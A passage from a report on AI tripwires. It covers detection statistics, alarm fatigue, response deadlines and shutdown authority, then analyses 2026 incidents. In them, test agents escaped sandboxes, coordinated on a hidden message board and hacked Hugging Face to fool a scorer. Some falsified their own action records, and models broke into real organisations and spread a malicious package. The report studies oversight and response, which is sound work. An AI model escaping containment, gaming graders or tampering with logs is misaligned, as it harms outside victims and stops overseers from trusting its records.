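| 0.1 SD | 0.005 | 1,840 days | 600 days |

With either method, someone who steals or causes damage slowly enough can continue for months or years before the alarm goes off. The sum still catches shifts much sooner than a limit on single daily readings, which, at the same rate of false alarms, would take about 300 days to catch a shift of one standard deviation.

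A better sensor can shorten the detection delay more than accepting extra false alarms does. For a shift of one standard deviation, accepting a false alarm every 100 days instead of every 10,000 reduces the delay from about 15 days to 6. Using a sensor on which the bad process causes a shift of two standard deviations reduces it from about 15 days to less than 5, without any extra false alarms.

More frequent readings can help even more. Xie and colleagues describe a run in which CUSUM catches a shift of 0.1 after 60 readings, which they note is two months at one reading a day but only a second at 60 readings a second. That run used a low threshold, which allows many more false alarms. With one reading a second and a false alarm every 10,000 days, the simple formula gives a delay of a little over an hour for the same shift. This assumes that each reading is new evidence, but readings taken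 a second apart often rise and fall together, so the gain is smaller in practice.

The calculations also assume that the designer knows what the data will look like after the change. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested how much this matters for a monitor that checks a language model's output as it appears, to detect when the model starts making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. A passage of invented text lasted about 11 tokens on average, so many alarms would have come after it had ended.

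Itkin attributes much of the gap to the score, which the detector had to learn from examples. The learned score used less than a quarter of the evidence in the data. A tripwire for a catastrophe would have even less to learn from, since its designers may have no examples of the bad process.

### A baseline that moves

CUSUM compares each reading with a fixed baseline for normal operation, but legitimate activity changes over time. A company that hires more staff sends more data, and a tripwire that still uses last year's average would soon raise false alarms every day. Updating the baseline regularly would reduce these false alarms, but a bad process that grows slowly then becomes part of the baseline.

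Public health agencies use alarms of this kind to spot disease outbreaks. The Early Aberration Reporting System compares the latest case count with the average of the previous seven. The simplest version, described in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, raises an alarm when the latest count is more than three standard deviations above that average, with the standard deviation calculated from the same seven counts.

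Suppose someone used this rule on a network link where traffic starts at 100 gigabytes a day and rises by 10 gigabytes every day. After 100 days, it has reached 1,100 gigabytes a day. The previous seven days have an average of 1,060 and a standard deviation of about 22. The alarm level is therefore about 1,125, so the traffic has grown elevenfold without triggering an alarm.

A steeper rise wouldn't trigger the alarm either. If traffic grows by r a day, it is always 4r above the baseline. The rise also spreads out the previous seven days' readings, giving them a standard deviation of about 2.16r. The gap is therefore always about 1.85 standard deviations, whatever the value of r, and the alarm triggers only above three. Random noise may still set it off occasionally.

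Leaving a gap between the baseline and the current day partly fixes this. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* describes a two-day "guard band" that keeps the start of an outbreak out of the baseline. This helps with outbreaks that build up over a few days. For a steady rise, it increases the difference between the current value and the baseline average to 6r, or about 2.8 standard deviations, which is still below the alarm level.

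Designers can keep a fixed reference alongside the moving one, such as an absolute limit or the average from a month that auditors have checked. A slow rise will eventually set off an alarm if it continues, but so will legitimate growth, so somebody has to find out whether the organisation authorised all of the increase. If they just raise the limit because business is good, any unauthorised increase becomes part of the new baseline, as it would with a moving reference.

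### What false alarms do to people

Designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds low so that the alarms miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* links this practice to many false alarms, after which operators trust the system less, respond more slowly, and sometimes don't respond at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and in hospitals it is usually called alarm fatigue.

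Some of the best measurements of false alarms come from intensive care. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in a San Francisco medical centre over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Most were silent messages on a screen, but each bed still produced 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Specialists then checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled one of six kinds of heart rhythm problem the hospital considered important, and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

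Drew and colleagues also describe a death at another hospital in 2010. The patient's monitor had given several alarms for a low heart rate before the heart stopped, but none of the staff on duty recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

About one in nine of the alarms that the specialists checked was real, a far higher share than in Anthropic's first scan. If nurses with a patient in front of them stop noticing alarms that are real that often, a security team is unlikely to take seriously an alarm that is real one time in a million.

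But the effect depends on how severe the alarm is. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. Responses to less severe alarms were about one second slower with an extra five alarms an hour, while responses to the most severe alarms slowed by that much only with an extra 128 an hour.

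This suggests that staff can still respond promptly to a small class of urgent alarms when many other alarms are sounding. However, the study couldn't measure how many alarms were false. Busy hours also bring more patients as well as more alarms, so the alarms may not have caused the delays. Research on drivers is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, and others in which the rate of false alarms made little difference to how often drivers complied.

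Anthropic had a related problem with its own reviewers in spring 2026, when it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating or were otherwise broken, and reviewers decided what to do about each flag. They sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the company kept training models on flawed environments for longer than it should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether fatigue was the reason. It has since begun tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

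For attempts to escape from a test environment, the company now relies less on such judgements. A classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The block works even if nobody believes the alarm, and a false alarm ends only one task.

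## When is there still time to stop the harm?

A correct alarm that everybody believes can still come too late. After the first observable sign of trouble, a tripwire has to go through three steps before the point of no return:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return

The right-hand side is the total time available for the three steps. In the network example, the first sign is unusual traffic and the point of no return is a complete copy of the weights. At 500 gigabytes an hour, the thief needs 120 minutes to copy all 1,000 gigabytes. The alarm goes off after 6 minutes, so a manager could take 90 minutes to approve cutting the link and still be in time.

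On a link ten times as fast, the whole copy takes 12 minutes. The alarm goes off after 36 seconds, because the thief reaches the 50-gigabyte limit sooner, but the manager still takes an hour and a half.

### Process safety time

Chemical engineers already design to this inequality. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, requires each safety function to bring the plant to a safe state within the "process safety time". This is the time between a failure in the plant and the hazardous event it would cause if the safety function did not act.

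Ed Marszal, a member of the committee responsible for the standard, explained a flaw in this definition in a January 2025 podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis. Suppose the pump that cools a reactor fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, and then the reactor warms up through its normal range before it reaches the trip point, the temperature that sets off the safety system. The thermometer also lags behind the reactor. The process safety time includes all these delays, even though the safety system can't act during them. The committee therefore planned to base the requirement on a shorter period, the "maximum equipment response time", which starts when the sensor reads the trip point.

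Suppose the sensor reads the trip point 240 seconds after the pump fails, and the vessel would burst at 280 seconds. The process safety time is 280 seconds, but the safety system has only the last 40 to act. Kenexis normally allows one second for the sensor, one for the computer that makes the decision and eight for the valve. Large valves need longer because valves close at about an inch per second. The table assumes that closing the valve stops the reaction at once.

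| Safety system | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, ordinary valve | 1 s | 1 s | 8 s | 10 s | 30 s to spare |
| Automatic, 30-inch valve | 1 s | 1 s | 30 s | 32 s | 8 s to spare |
| Operator decides, ordinary valve | 1 s | 60 s | 8 s | 69 s | 29 s too late |

A designer who compared these totals with the full 280 seconds would have approved all three systems.

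Eight seconds to spare may not be enough either, because equipment slows with age. A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the available time. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calculates that this margin covers a system that slows by about 7% a year for ten years. If the 30-inch valve slowed at that rate, it would miss the deadline in its fourth year. Emergency procedures can slow too, as staff leave and contact lists go out of date.

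Carmakers use a similar quantity. The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines the "fault tolerant time interval" as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and the car must detect the fault and react within that time. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record exactly when a fault begins but have relied on subjective judgement to say when the hazard begins. The deadline for stopping an AI catastrophe is much more uncertain because nobody can rehearse one at full scale. Designers may have to guess it even if they know to the second how long a response takes.

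### Finding out in time, and being able to act

The theory of hidden faults has a version of the inequality that counts events instead of seconds. An observer will detect a diagnosable fault within a bounded number of events, but the harm may happen before then. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* (Qiu and Kumar, 2005) points out that the observer also has to detect the fault before the system's behaviour becomes unsafe. Andrea Paoli and Stéphane Lafortune had already named this property safe diagnosability. *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems* (Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune, 2008) then added a stronger property, safe controllability.

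- A system is **safe diagnosable** if, after every fault, the observer becomes certain of the fault within a bounded number of events and before the system carries out any forbidden sequence.
- It is **safe controllable** if, in addition, every path from that moment to a forbidden sequence contains an earlier event that the controller can block.

The heating system whose valve can stick shut might have a boiler that cracks if it gets hot with no water flowing through it. The observer learns that the valve is stuck when the controller sends an open command and the meter shows no flow. The table shows what happens after the open command in three designs.

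| Design | Events after the open command | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Gas burner, slow meter | burner lights, boiler cracks, meter shows no flow | diagnosable only |
| Coal fire already burning, fast meter | meter shows no flow, boiler cracks | safe diagnosable |
| Gas burner, fast meter | meter shows no flow, burner lights, boiler cracks | safe controllable |

With the coal fire, the owner knows the boiler is about to crack but can't do anything about it, whereas the gas burner and the fast meter allow the controller to keep the burner from lighting.

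Qiu and Kumar also give a shortcut for checking whether detection comes in time. An engineer first checks that the fault is diagnosable, then looks only at the runs that are one event away from becoming unsafe. If such a run contains a fault, an observer must already be certain of it. In their example, no observer can tell a faulty run from a healthy one until a particular event has happened twice. That is too late if the second occurrence is already unsafe, but soon enough if the system becomes unsafe one event later. Delaying the harm can therefore make up for slow detection without new sensors.

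### Actions a monitor can only watch

Safe controllability depends on which events the controller can block. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds the same distinction to Schneider's theory of monitors, dividing actions into those the monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.

They compare two rules. The first forbids anyone to log in for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing every login until enough time has passed. The second requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within three time units. The monitor can't enforce this rule because, as Schneider argued, it can't stop the clock.

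Both are safety properties, so meeting Schneider's requirements isn't enough. In general, the action that makes a violation unavoidable must also be one the monitor can block. An outcome-based tripwire defined by the harm itself, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, often fails this test because no monitor can block a death or a financial loss.

The designer can instead look for the last action that can be blocked before the harm, even if an earlier action created the danger. In an example from Basin and colleagues, most parts of a computer system can't stop an administrator from giving a user new permissions, but each part can still reject the user's later requests.

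### How fast intruders work

Computer intrusions provide the best current data on how much time defenders have. The security company CrowdStrike measured how long criminals took to move from the first machine they entered to others on the same network (*2026 Global Threat Report*, 2026). The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the criminals began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike's later *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

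BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports a broader figure than those extremes, from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In its review of more than 750 incidents in 2025, the time attackers needed to get data out fell from 285 minutes the year before to 72.

AI agents can also speed up long and complicated attacks. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a 2026 ransomware case in which a human attacker set the goals and AI agents did most of the work. The agents got through a company's defences in less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that teams of people would have needed about two weeks. The techniques weren't unusually advanced, but the agents saved time by reading the result of each step and starting the next one immediately. They failed to plant hidden access in the company's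 infrastructure code because a fixed rule blocked unapproved changes, however fast the requests came.

Defenders usually take much longer to notice an intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the cases Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Because many organisations delete their records after 90 days, investigators could no longer find out how these intruders had got in.

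Fourteen days is 280 times as long as 72 minutes. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of cases, and neither set is likely to include many attacks that automatic defences stopped at once. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures, not to AI. Still, modest improvements in detection would not close a gap this large.

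An outcome-based tripwire avoids part of this delay because it doesn't depend on finding the intruder. The traffic alarm goes off when the weights begin to leave, even if the thief has been inside for months. But the time to respond also starts then, and the figures suggest it is minutes or hours, so a response that depends on a meeting will often be too late.

### How hard the harm is to stop

Switching off an AI ends only some of the harms it causes. A scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, takes this into account by rating cases in which people lose control of an AI on severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Persistence covers both how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions by the AI and how hard it is to stop the process it has already started.

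The scale has three levels. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction. An outcome-based tripwire can trigger on the harm itself in a deviation, but it must trigger before the harm in a strict loss of control. In bounded cases, its value depends on how much damage happens before the response takes effect.

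The scale doesn't show how much time there is to stop the harm. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Because the scenarios contained little information about persistence, the researchers used the cost estimates to rate that too, on the grounds that harm which lasts longer usually costs more. Their graph therefore puts a $100 billion disaster that unfolds over a year in the same place as one that is over in a minute, although a tripwire could catch the first and would have almost no chance of catching the second.

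### What a shutdown costs, and who can order it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they interrupt. More drastic responses harm more people and require higher authority.

| Class | Response | Collateral cost | Who would order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate a system or shut down a single data centre | Loss of the services that run there | The developer or operator |
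| 1 | Shut down many data centres, disconnect networks, disable robots | Widespread loss of digital services, possibly a breakdown of supply chains | National authorities, or several governments together |
| 2 | Shut down power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people | The highest political level |

Much of this authority doesn't exist yet. Gruetzemacher thinks that preparing the more drastic steps would require new national security arrangements, which are politically difficult. In the United States, the Kill Switch Act would let one cabinet secretary order a shutdown. If an AI were running in several countries, their governments would have to act together. They would need to agree on a procedure beforehand, because negotiating it during the emergency would use up the time left to stop the harm.

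The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is large. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three, so the authorities would probably have to go from closing one site to restricting many. They would also have to know where the hardware is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates chip-shipment tracking and data-centre controls as technically ready. But in 2025 there were still no working prototypes of chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use.

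According to the same paper, finding copies of the AI could be "very difficult or effectively impossible" if they are running on many personal computers. The last resorts it lists for further research include shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. It is unclear whether even these would work.

The shutdown also does more damage the longer it lasts, and the authorities can't safely restore everything as soon as the AI has stopped. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts the incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people reconnect the network while a hostile AI still has dormant copies, those copies can restart the incident. The shutdown therefore has to last until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

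### Why people wait for certainty

A costly response is only worth ordering if the danger is likely enough. Suppose a shutdown costs C and would prevent a harm of H if the alarm is real. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, the shutdown pays off on average when pH is greater than C, or

p > C / H

Collecting enough evidence to reach that probability takes time. Suppose the possible harm is $100 billion and the initial chance of a real attack is one in a million. As in the earlier examples, an attack shifts each daily reading by one standard deviation, so the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.5 a day during an attack. The costs in the table are invented.

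| Response | Cost | Probability needed | Days of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one service | $100,000 | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Close a region's data centres | $1 billion | 1% | 18 |
| Disconnect a country's networks | $50 billion | 50% | 28 |

If the point of no return is on day 20, an official who follows the formula would close the data centres in time, but would still be waiting for enough evidence to justify disconnecting the networks. The delay comes from the cost of the response, not from carelessness or slowness, and it is longest for the responses needed against the worst threats.

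In practice, officials may wait even longer. A needless shutdown does visible damage, and the public will know who ordered it, whereas it is hard to prove that a shutdown prevented a catastrophe. Collecting more evidence is also reasonable while there is still time to act. But this requires knowing the deadline, and if officials estimate it a week too late, a decision that seemed prudent comes when the harm can no longer be stopped.

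Gruetzemacher says the decision to carry out a Class 2 shutdown needs verification with extremely high confidence, but he concedes that such confidence is unlikely to come quickly. He therefore suggests that the shutdown may make more sense as a final measure, and that operators may need rules for acting without orders if they can't reach anyone in charge.

Making the response less harmful can also shorten the wait. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power for an emergency shutdown, so that officials are more willing to order one. In the example, if these preparations cut the cost of disconnecting the networks from $50 billion to $1 billion, the official would need 18 days of evidence instead of 28 and could act before the deadline on day 20.

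### What automatic responses gain and risk

An automatic response removes most of the decision time because people decide in advance, when they choose the threshold. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher calls such mechanisms circuit breakers and thinks companies and governments could install them for AI now, with fairly little political difficulty.

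Besides being faster, automated responses can take several steps at once. In the ransomware case, the AI agents had set up several independent ways to get back into the company's systems, so closing one would have left the others open. Unit 42 recommends automated responses that simultaneously cancel passwords and access keys, freeze software updates and isolate cloud accounts. A team taking these steps by hand would give the agents time to react after each one.

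The main risk of an automatic response is a false alarm with nobody there to overrule it. Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic responses generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a single mistake could cut off power and water to a country. He makes an exception when the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond, but even then he would set the threshold for triggering an automatic response extremely high.

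Even a much smaller shutdown can be expensive, since restarting a refinery can take a long time. A case study in the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a way to avoid some needless stops. Engineers added a delay to one of the automatic triggers so that the plant's ordinary controls had time to correct a mild problem first, and they used a computer simulation to check that the plant stayed safe during the delay. They could allow the delay only because they knew how fast the plant can become dangerous. Designers of AI tripwires often don't know how fast the danger can develop in their case.

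Circuit breakers are useful partly because people can reset them quickly. This works well after an accident, such as several AI systems reacting to each other too fast, but automatic restarts are risky if the AI is hostile, because it could wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore wants systems to restart in a restricted "safe mode" and stay in it until someone has checked them. He also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself stops working properly. An attacker then can't get past the breaker by disabling it, but an ordinary defect in the breaker will also shut down a healthy system.

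Designers can combine the speed of a machine with the judgement of a person by automating only a mild response. For example, when the network alarm goes off, the switch could slow the link to 20 gigabytes an hour instead of cutting it. The thief would then need at least 47 hours to copy the remaining 950 gigabytes. The manager, who needs an hour and a half, would have plenty of time to investigate, even on the fast link that could otherwise have carried the whole copy in 12 minutes. A false alarm would only give the staff a slow connection for an afternoon.

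## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about late detection?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen the first sign of trouble more than six weeks earlier and had since investigated two alerts. After the break-in became public, Anthropic searched its own records and found four intrusions by its models. OpenAI found that one of its agents had also broken into an Australian government website in June. None was a catastrophe, but the published dates are detailed enough to check each case against the three conditions.

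### Three signs before the break-in

ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in a closed environment without direct internet access and intended the agents to work separately. OpenAI left out the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the model's full ability.

Agents had already got around such limits in earlier training runs. In May they began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal server, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that an internal team noticed the notes and the disallowed internet access around that time, but describes no response.

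On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Security staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the shared server to exchange messages and reach further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on July 4, which led to another alert on July 5. This time the investigators found an unauthorised account and other evidence that the agents had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt server with the known flaws blocked. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on July 8 (UTC).

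| Date | Sign | Decision | Time left before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team notices agents' notes and disallowed internet access | None reported | About 46 days |
| June 27 | Alert about network scanning, traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue | 14 days |
| July 5 | Alert after the server fails; unauthorised account found | Rebuild the server and resume testing | More than 5 days |

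Human intruders often leave defenders only minutes or hours to respond. In this case, even a committee that met weekly would have had time to stop the test after the June alert.

### The break-in and its discovery

Early on Saturday, July 11, agents obtained secret credentials from Hugging Face's servers. They ran their first commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, July 13, and disclosed the attack on July 16, when it still did not know whose agents had carried it out.

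The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, when agents were attacking its internal systems, and staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI realised from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

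Hugging Face had found the attack with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which language models separate real security signals from everyday noise. A correlation between several signals exposed the intruders. About two and a half days passed between the first theft of credentials and the cut-off, far less than the median of 14 days in Mandiant's cases. But the agents had gained administrator-level access in less than a day. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

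The second condition also affected the company's investigators. They tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The investigators switched to an open model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

The damage was small considering how much access the agents had. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. They also copied private source code, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that other developers download. The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage at least as much as the defence did.

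### Why correct alerts didn't stop the test

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) blames inadequate monitoring that failed to alert the researchers running the test. This explanation fits July 8 to July 19, when agents had internet access and OpenAI reports no alarm. It doesn't explain June 27 or July 5, when the monitoring tools raised correct alerts and staff investigated them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts more weight on OpenAI's failure to act on the warning signs it had.

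OpenAI does not explain its advice of June 27. A likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and scanning a network is an ordinary first step. Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it treated real attacks as exercises. But the staff had also found agents exchanging messages, which no authorised run of this test should have produced, so the record already contained enough to distinguish this run from a fault-free one.

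A team had noticed such messages in May, but that information apparently didn't reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI writes that even in early July, these leaders didn't know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

The July 5 response had a different weakness. In Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI contained the incident without neutralising the threat, since it repaired the server but left the same kind of agents running. Most of the later activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. A message board and internet access had been available during that training, and on July 8 the model's agents set up a new board by another method.

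An outcome-based tripwire could have required less of the staff. Suppose the rule had been to halt all ExploitGym runs as soon as any agent contacted an outside machine. The first contact after the restart came more than three days before the break-in. It was a visit to a public page that lists software bugs, which is harmless in itself, so the rule would have had to cover every contact. The sensor would also have had to cover indirect routes, because the agents had no direct connection to the internet and a meter only on their own machines could have missed the visit.

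Pausing a test costs little compared with the other shutdowns discussed so far. If a week's pause had cost $1 million and a break-in at another company would have cost $50 million, pausing would have been worthwhile if the probability of a break-in was above 2%. After June 27, it would have been hard to argue that the probability was lower than that.

In line with this reasoning, OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders should pause an activity if its monitors raise one of their most severe alerts and the responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. The rule removes the delay of waiting for certainty, but it offers less protection when staff confidently reach the wrong conclusion, as they did on June 27.

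The rule would have made more difference on July 19. The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. A pause within the first hour would have come before all of this.

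### What the agents did to the records

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

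Hugging Face had concluded that the agents attacked it to steal the test solutions. METR found that they did so mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating. They believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly.

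The same belief led agents to tamper with the records. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in doing so, and in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), agents falsified the record of their own actions. Every case METR found was a small, obvious trial. More skilful falsification would be harder to notice, and METR can't rule out having missed some. The agents almost always wanted to deceive the scorer, not people, but OpenAI wasn't running the check they feared.

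OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Either way, agents have altered a record that people might have relied on, so the diamond vault is no longer only a thought experiment. A tripwire's sensor should therefore be out of the agents' reach, as a network meter can be if its credentials aren't stored where the agents can read them.

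METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over several visits and used AI tools that METR calls often unreliable for much of the reading. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI set the period they could study, in practice July 7 to 13. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

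Their agreement also excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's response to the incident, and they didn't check OpenAI's account. The evidence about who at OpenAI noticed what, and what they decided, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company has reasons to present its decisions favourably, but its account is embarrassing enough to be credible on the main points. OpenAI admits that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

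### Intrusions that nobody noticed

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It found signs that models might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

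The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth that the first search had missed. It had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

Anthropic later reported that each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person or program checking for outside connections every hour could have caught the intrusions partway. The transcripts recorded everything, but nobody was reading them. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations described in its July report, and neither had noticed an intruder. In one of the incidents, the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

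One run stopped early because the model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from various points, the model usually continued the attack. Anthropic thinks the early stop may have been luck, so relying on the model to stop itself is a poor substitute for an alarm.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Reaching this view took weeks, even with the full transcripts. A test machine's contact with a stranger's server was detectable from the first minute, regardless of what the model believed.

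### One hour at the package registry

An outside alarm worked in one of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to Anthropic, PyPI's own security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic did not find the event in its records until late July.

Even an hour was too long for some victims, because 15 systems had downloaded and run the package by then. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. For each victim, the harm became irreversible when its machine ran the code, so removing the package later couldn't undo it.

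The removal protected everyone who would have installed the package afterwards. At a steady rate of fifteen systems an hour, that would be 360 a day. PyPI's response therefore met the third condition for these later users, but not for the first victims. A tripwire can work when harm spreads from one victim to the next, because stopping the spread at any point protects those it hasn't reached. A tripwire that protects only later victims wouldn't be good enough if the first victim were a power grid.

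### Twelve weeks in Australia

The agent that broke into the Australian website was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. On June 19, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one government agency and turned to a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it obtained both public and non-public files there. The government didn't believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

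Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of billions of old runs and had recorded it internally by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia's address for tips from the public. The agency's security staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials didn't hear about it until nine days after the email.

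The agency confirmed the flaw 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it, and the agency took about five to read the email and check the claim. Better detection at OpenAI would have shortened only the first period. For the four weeks after August 12, OpenAI had a record of a flaw in a government system, but the system's owner hadn't heard about it. Anyone else who discovered the flaw during that time could have used it.

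Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. The agent had finished its task long before then, so an earlier email about the breach couldn't have stopped this intrusion, though it could have prevented a second one.

### Which condition failed

The table gives the first observable sign in each case, even if nobody saw it at the time.

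| Incident | First sign | First alarm | Interruption | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Late May: disallowed internet access | June 27: alert about network scanning | July 13: Hugging Face cuts access; July 19: OpenAI starts stopping the runs | Distinction in June; interruption after July 5; detection at OpenAI from July 8 to 19 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January: outside connection in the transcript | August: search of old records | None reported | Detection |
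| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July: outside connection in the transcript | July: search of old records | None reported | Detection |
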